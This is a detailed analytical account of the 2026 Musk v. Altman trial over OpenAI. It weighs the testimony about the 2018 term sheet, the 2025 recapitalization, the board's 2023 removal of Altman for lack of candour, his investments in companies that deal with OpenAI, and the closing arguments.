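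The second document is more damaging to Altman. In February 2022 he shared with Microsoft a plan for handling the "challenges" of a nonprofit controlling an increasingly commercial business. One aim was to "[r]emove Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Under US tax law, a charity can lose its exemption if it serves private interests more than incidentally. The plan would have reduced that risk by ending the charity's control rather than by making the business serve the charity more closely. ChatGPT was released nine months later, so its success cannot explain the plan.

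OpenAI argued at trial that the nonprofit's board can still appoint and dismiss the company's executives. Molo asked Altman, who sits on that board, whether he would ever fire himself. "I have no current plans to do so," Altman said. He testified that chief executives commonly sit on their companies' boards, WIRED reported. That is true of ordinary companies, but this board is also supposed to protect a charity's interests against those of the business Altman runs.

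### The 2018 term sheet

Altman's best evidence that he had been open with Musk was a four-page term sheet summarizing the terms for investing in OpenAI LP. He emailed it to Musk on 31 August 2018, and Musk did not reply. It included the profit caps and advice to investors to think of their money as a donation.

Altman testified that he had also explained the plan to Musk in person. He recalled a "good vibes meeting" with Musk and Zilis where Musk spent a long time showing them memes on his phone. Zilis texted afterwards that she was glad Musk had been able to think about "the investment thing so it won't irk him later", Lopatto and Field reported. According to Altman, Musk raised no objection but declined to invest because he no longer funded start-ups he did not control.

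Musk admitted on the stand, "I didn't read the whole document." Savitt then turned to Musk's deposition, in which Musk had said several times that he did not think he had read it or looked at it closely. Savitt asked him to identify any objection he had made in 2018 or 2019, but Musk only repeated that he accepted a capped for-profit arm, according to Lopatto and Field. The Verge's *We're still talking about whether Musk read the term sheet* reported that Musk did not seem sure what the cap on Microsoft's investments was when Savitt asked about it. Nadella said Musk had never contacted him to object to the deals, though they had each other's phone numbers.

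In his closing rebuttal, Molo called the defence's point about the unread pages a "crazy argument". He said Musk had "one or two other things going on" and was not going to read about a company he did not want to invest in, Courthouse News reported. This explains why Musk did not read the document, but it does not help him much on the deadline for suing, because Altman had sent it to him personally and Musk was still paying OpenAI's rent.

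Molo did better with Altman. He went through Microsoft terms from after 2020 and had Altman confirm that none was in the 2018 term sheet. Lopatto mocked the exercise because nobody had negotiated those terms in 2018, but that helps Musk. He could learn from the term sheet that OpenAI planned a for-profit company with capped returns, but not that Microsoft would gain rights to nearly all OpenAI's technology or that OpenAI would later abolish the cap.

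Altman's next message to Musk about the company was also incomplete. In March 2019 he wrote that all investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit". This was reasonable as a warning that they might lose everything, but four months later Microsoft invested under terms that capped its return at 20 times its money. Musk's lawyers say OpenAI agreed to keep that multiple out of the public announcement.

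Musk and Altman argued about the Microsoft deals again by text in October 2022, while OpenAI was negotiating the $10 billion investment. Musk called it a "bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree it feels bad," and offered him equity in the company. Altman told the jury he had only been trying to calm Musk down, and Molo asked whether the offer was a bribe. The judge's ruling shows that the caps on returns remained until 2025, although the Daily Journal described the 2023 deal as removing them.

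The date of the texts also conflicts with Altman's testimony, as paraphrased by Piedmont Exedra, that Musk was fine with OpenAI's plans until ChatGPT succeeded. Musk was already complaining before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### The 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would give up the capped structure. On 28 October 2025 it turned the for-profit company into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, the kind of company that Brockman's 2017 notes called a b-corp. Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and the nonprofit has 26%, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*. Employees and other investors own the rest. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion at the time, according to Ithildin. At that valuation, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion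 and the nonprofit's about $130 billion.

Nadella acknowledged that Microsoft now owns more of the company than the charity does, and again said this was because Microsoft had taken the risk. The change also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI, which the original agreements had withheld. The cap and the AGI exclusion, both removed in the same year, had been the main terms reserving the largest possible gains for the charity.

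Whether the charity gained or lost from the recapitalization depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. By the figures in Musk's filing, again leaving out the annual increases, the two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount if total profits reach about $353 billion. The recapitalization gives it more if profits are lower than that, and less if OpenAI produces the extraordinary wealth the cap was designed for. At $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive 26% of total profits, or $260 billion, instead of $739 billion under the old claim. These amounts are rough, because the 20% annual increases would have made the old claim less valuable and new share sales can shrink the 26%.

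Altman testified that OpenAI removed the caps only after its leaders had changed their view of what it needed to stay competitive. He said that at every step he had done his best "to maximize the value of the nonprofit". The size of the nonprofit's stake is evidence for that. But OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The size of the stake does not rebut that part of Musk's case, because a charity can become very rich while losing influence over the technology it was founded to develop.

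In his 2025 deposition, Altman had been more cautious about what the company was worth. Asked whether he agreed it was worth at least $500 billion, he said this was the price between willing buyers and willing sellers, "so I won't argue with it". When the lawyer pressed him for his own view, Altman said that as an outside investor he would "absolutely love to buy" shares at a valuation of $300 billion or somewhat higher. At $500 billion, he said, "things need to go right, but could be."

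This does not contradict his trial testimony. By May 2026 the company's valuation had passed $800 billion, and 26% of that is about $208 billion. But his $200 billion figure relies on the kind of market price he had declined to fully endorse a year earlier. At the $300 billion he was happy to pay in 2025, the same stake would be worth $78 billion.

The jury heard only part of the recapitalization's history. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had investigated it and signed off on it, and Musk asked the judge in February 2026 to keep their investigations out of the trial, according to MLex's *Musk files motions in limine seeking to limit scope of California trial* (2026). Her order on the parties' requests to exclude evidence, *Motions in Limine and Daubert Motion* (2026), granted his request at least in part.

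In the second week of the trial, an expert witness discussed the recapitalization and the removal of the cap came up, which strained the arrangement. On 11 May, the day before Altman testified, OpenAI's lawyers asked to tell the jury what the attorneys general had concluded. Gonzalez Rogers was annoyed with Musk's side, which she had told not to go into detail. She said she had based her ruling on Molo's assurance that the recapitalization was not a focus of the trial.

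OpenAI had good reason to want the attorneys general's approval in evidence. Attorneys general traditionally enforce charitable trusts, and jurors who heard that the profit cap had been removed might reasonably wonder whether any regulator had reviewed the change. But the approval would not have settled Musk's claim, because it concerned the 2025 terms and not what Altman told Musk in 2017.

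## Whether Altman was candid about his removal and his financial interests

Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) observed that after two weeks of testimony, neither side had shown the jury a "smoking-gun" document. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". Musk's lawyers therefore attacked Altman's honesty, mostly on two subjects that had little to do with what he told Musk in 2017: why OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, and his investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

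### The evidence about the removal

When the board dismissed Altman, it said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". At trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley to give details of that claim. The jury saw the last three only in video recordings of their depositions.

In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had sent a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Bloomberg Government reported that Sutskever told the jury he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the removal.

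The most serious accusation concerns a safety review. Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

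McCauley also gave this incident as one reason for the removal. In her deposition, the questioner identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, and she said the directors had seen screenshots. But Sutskever testified that the screenshots in that part of his memo all came from Murati and that he had never asked Kwon about them. He told Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati did have firsthand knowledge, so the accusation is strong, but the other witnesses add little to it.

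Molo also made the incident sound worse than Murati had. He asked Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, The Mendocino Voice reported. The jury had heard Murati say a day earlier that she made sure the model in her account went through the safety board. If that model was GPT-4 Turbo, as the other depositions suggest, her evidence supports the claim that Altman made a false statement but contradicts the claim that the model was released without a review.

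McCauley agreed in her deposition that five other incidents had contributed to the removal, according to Heath:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He had not disclosed that OpenAI released a test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review.
- He had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
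- He had misrepresented McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board.

The lawyer supplied these descriptions and McCauley mostly answered "Yes", so her answers are better evidence of her complaints about Altman than of what happened. The ChatGPT incident has the most support. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter and was "used to the board not being very informed about things", Lopatto and Field reported. Zilis, who was on the board at the time, said all the directors had voiced "extreme concern". She works for Musk and has four children with him, but she also sent Altman a warm message of support after his removal. Failing to tell the board about a major product is a serious lapse by a chief executive, but it is not a lie.

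Toner said the directors acted on a pattern rather than a single event. She said the pattern included Altman's resistance to oversight and "his manipulation of board processes", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. As an example, her deposition describes an April 2023 email in which Altman suggested to the board that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a product that used several firms' language models. But the board had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and Quora was not doing so. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had begun supervising the company more actively.

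Two of Altman's main accusers came to oppose his removal, though neither said the accusations were false. Murati wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She described her criticism of him as "completely management related". She also runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has a commercial interest in OpenAI's difficulties. Sutskever called the board inexperienced and the removal "rushed", and said he withdrew his support for it because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed".

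### Altman's account

Altman's sworn account of his removal comes from the trial, because none of the known public passages from his deposition covers it. He told the jury that he was completely shocked and that the directors would not explain what they meant by his lack of candour. He said he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they told him it was too late to stop.

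Molo repeatedly brought up the board's phrase "consistently candid". The Daily Journal reported that Altman replied, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and pointed out that "they asked me to come back the next morning". The invitation is weak evidence about the board's original motive, because staff had begun to resign and the directors may have wanted him back to save the company. Altman also attributed the removal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". The published accounts of his testimony contain no detailed answer on the safety review, the test in India or the attempt to remove D'Angelo.

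Altman's return also raised the question of whether he had helped choose the board that would supervise him. Altman said he would come back only if the old board left and a new one took over that was "stable" and "would work with me". Molo showed the jury texts from the weekend after the removal in which Altman, Nadella and Bret Taylor, a technology executive who later became the new board's chair, discussed who should join it. Altman answered that he had needed reassurance before returning and that the directors who dismissed him had appointed their successors, according to WIRED.

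That is a fair answer on the formal procedure, but by then the old directors had little bargaining power. McCauley testified in her deposition that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about Altman. Altman had proposed Taylor for the board before, and she recalled, with some uncertainty, that Taylor himself had said his long acquaintance with Altman might be a conflict.

### The questions about honesty

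Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. When Molo suggested that Altman didn't know, he replied, "I'll just amend my answer to yes" (Harrison Dupré, *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*).

Reports differ on how Altman answered when asked whether the jury should believe him. According to the Daily Journal, he said that it should. WIRED, which said its version was the best it could capture, gave his answer as "That's up to them." Both reported that he admitted to sometimes telling untruths. He denied lying to advance his business interests and said he did not think he had misled people he did business with.

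Molo then went through Altman's accusers one by one. Besides the four witnesses, he named Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI and helped found its rival Anthropic. He also raised a claim that Altman had exaggerated the number of daily users of Loopt, a start-up Altman ran nearly 15 years earlier. Altman denied having created a "toxic culture of lying", as McCauley had alleged in her deposition, and said he had not heard her testimony. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) had reported the accusation five days before. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman was unaware of what the four witnesses had said but did not agree with it.

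After more than ten minutes of this, Gonzalez Rogers wanted Molo to move on. OpenAI's lawyers objected when he brought up a *New Yorker* profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow, and the judge quickly ended that line of questioning. She reminded the jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence". OpenAI's lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew.

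The complaint is fair about Loopt and the magazine profile, since Molo was repeating what people had said outside court. It is much weaker about Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, because all four had testified under oath about events they took part in, and OpenAI's lawyers could question them.

### Companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman owns no shares in OpenAI directly, while Brockman's stake is worth about $30 billion. To argue that Altman had enriched himself, Musk's lawyers therefore had to look mainly at his other investments. In the deposition, a lawyer asked which of the companies he had backed while at Y Combinator, the start-up programme he used to run, had done business with OpenAI. Altman named Reddit, mentioned Helion, a company developing fusion power, and said "our conflicts committee keeps track of all this".

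Molo showed the jury a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. His remaining stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026).

| Company | Deposition, 2025 | Trial, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Had done business with OpenAI | Altman helped negotiate a data deal; he had sold his stake by the end of 2025 |
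| Helion | Had "not yet done business" with OpenAI | Stake of about $1.65 billion; agreement with OpenAI in 2024 |
| Stripe (payments) | Not mentioned in the published answer | Stake of $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | Not mentioned in the published answer | Stake of $258 million |
| Cerebras (chips) | Not mentioned in the published answer | Stake of $3.2 million; $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI |

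The missing names do not show that Altman hid anything, because the question covered only some of his investments and he said he could not give a complete list from memory. His answer about Helion raises more doubt about his candor. He said in 2025 that OpenAI had "not yet done business" with the company and planned to do so only if its technology worked, although the two companies had signed an agreement about future energy supplies in 2024.

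Altman told the jury that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and that the agreement gave it "the opportunity to do that in the future". His deposition answer is accurate if doing business means buying something, but someone who heard only that answer would not have known about the signed agreement. The published accounts of the cross-examination don't mention Molo confronting him with the difference.

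Altman's main defence was that he had disclosed his conflicts and recused himself. When Molo asked what the recusal covered, he said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. It did not cover suggesting the Helion deal. Altman testified that in late 2022, when he chaired Helion's board, he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with the company and vouched for it as a good deal. He owns about a third of Helion. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the 2024 agreement came, and did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026.

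Zilis testified that the idea of betting on such a speculative technology "felt super out of left field", but she acknowledged that Altman and Brockman had both told the board about their stakes in Helion.

His use of the word "recusal" is hardest to accept for OpenAI's content deal with Reddit, because he helped negotiate it rather than staying out. OpenAI agreed the deal in May 2024, and GeekWire put its value at $200 million. Altman's Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million on the day the company went public that year. He testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the background best. He called this a "standard corporate recusal" because other people were in the room and the board approved the final terms, which are real safeguards.

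Toner said in her deposition that the directors discovered Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund only after people at a dinner asked D'Angelo about its structure. She objected that Altman had not told them, since he was supposed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman testified that he never received money from the fund and held it temporarily for tax reasons, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity. That explanation does not address why he had not told the directors.

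### The Senate statement

When Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied, "No, I'm paid enough for health insurance, I have no equity in OpenAI," according to AIChief. At trial he confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Molo asked whether he had failed to disclose this to the Senate.

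The statement was true on the reading most favourable to Altman. People normally use "equity" to mean shares they own themselves, and someone with money in a fund does not own the shares the fund holds. He was also giving a quick answer to a question about his pay, not filling in a financial disclosure form.

In Molo's view, Altman misled the senators. Kennedy wanted to know whether Altman was making money, and an interest that grows with OpenAI's value is relevant to that question no matter how he holds it. A listener would reasonably have concluded that Altman had no financial stake in the company at all.

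The statement was probably accurate but incomplete. How much the omission matters depends partly on the size of the interest, which press accounts of his testimony do not give. The omission is also relevant to Toner's complaint because, by her account, the board considered directors independent only if they had no financial interest in OpenAI, a stricter standard than owning no equity.

### The closing arguments

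On 14 May, Molo told the jurors that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman" and could not win if the jury distrusted him, according to California Insider. Molo also said five people who had known and worked with Altman had "called him a liar under oath", The Durango Herald reported. This summary left out important differences in the testimony. Sutskever and McCauley had spoken of lying in general terms, Murati had identified a particular false statement, and Toner had described a wider problem with honesty and oversight.

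Molo also used Altman's testimony about the nonprofit's $200 billion stake against him. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Molo said a bank robber who takes $1 million cannot defend himself by pointing to the $100 million he left behind. The comparison works only if the founders took something that belonged to the charity, which was the point in dispute.

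OpenAI's lawyers called the attack on Altman "character assassination" and spent much of their time on Musk's credibility instead. Eddy said Musk's testimony was "contradicted by every other witness and all the documents". That was an exaggeration, since Musk's 2017 emails support his claim that he expected his control to be temporary. Savitt mocked the idea that "the Midas touch of Elon Musk" had made OpenAI what it was. Altman similarly described Musk as a founder who damaged morale and then left.

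Molo was wrong that the defence depended on Altman. Sutskever, one of Altman's harshest critics, had also testified that nobody promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and the jury decided the case on the timing of Musk's lawsuit.

### The congressional inquiry

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May, four days before Altman testified. The committee was investigating whether executives use charities' money to inflate the value of companies they have a personal stake in (House Oversight Committee, 2026). Comer asked for a briefing, from a senior OpenAI lawyer or other relevant officer, about the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' conflicts of interest. He also asked for the audit committee's records and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies going back to 2015, all by 22 May. The letter was a request, not a subpoena,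 and did not ask for Altman's personal financial records.

Comer relied on press coverage, including reports of what the trial had revealed about Brockman's investments. He also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Altman's stake of roughly a third would then have been worth more than $10 billion on paper, before any dilution from new shares.

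On the day Altman testified, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before its expected stock market listing. The commission declined to comment. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization, were not among the ten.

Neither Comer's committee nor OpenAI appears to have announced any further step in the House inquiry by early December 2026. The inquiry's future may soon depend on Robert Garcia, the committee's senior Democrat, who received a copy of Comer's letter. Garcia is expected to become chairman in the new Congress in January 2027, according to CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* (2026), and his preparations in November concerned the Trump administration and the Trump family's business dealings.
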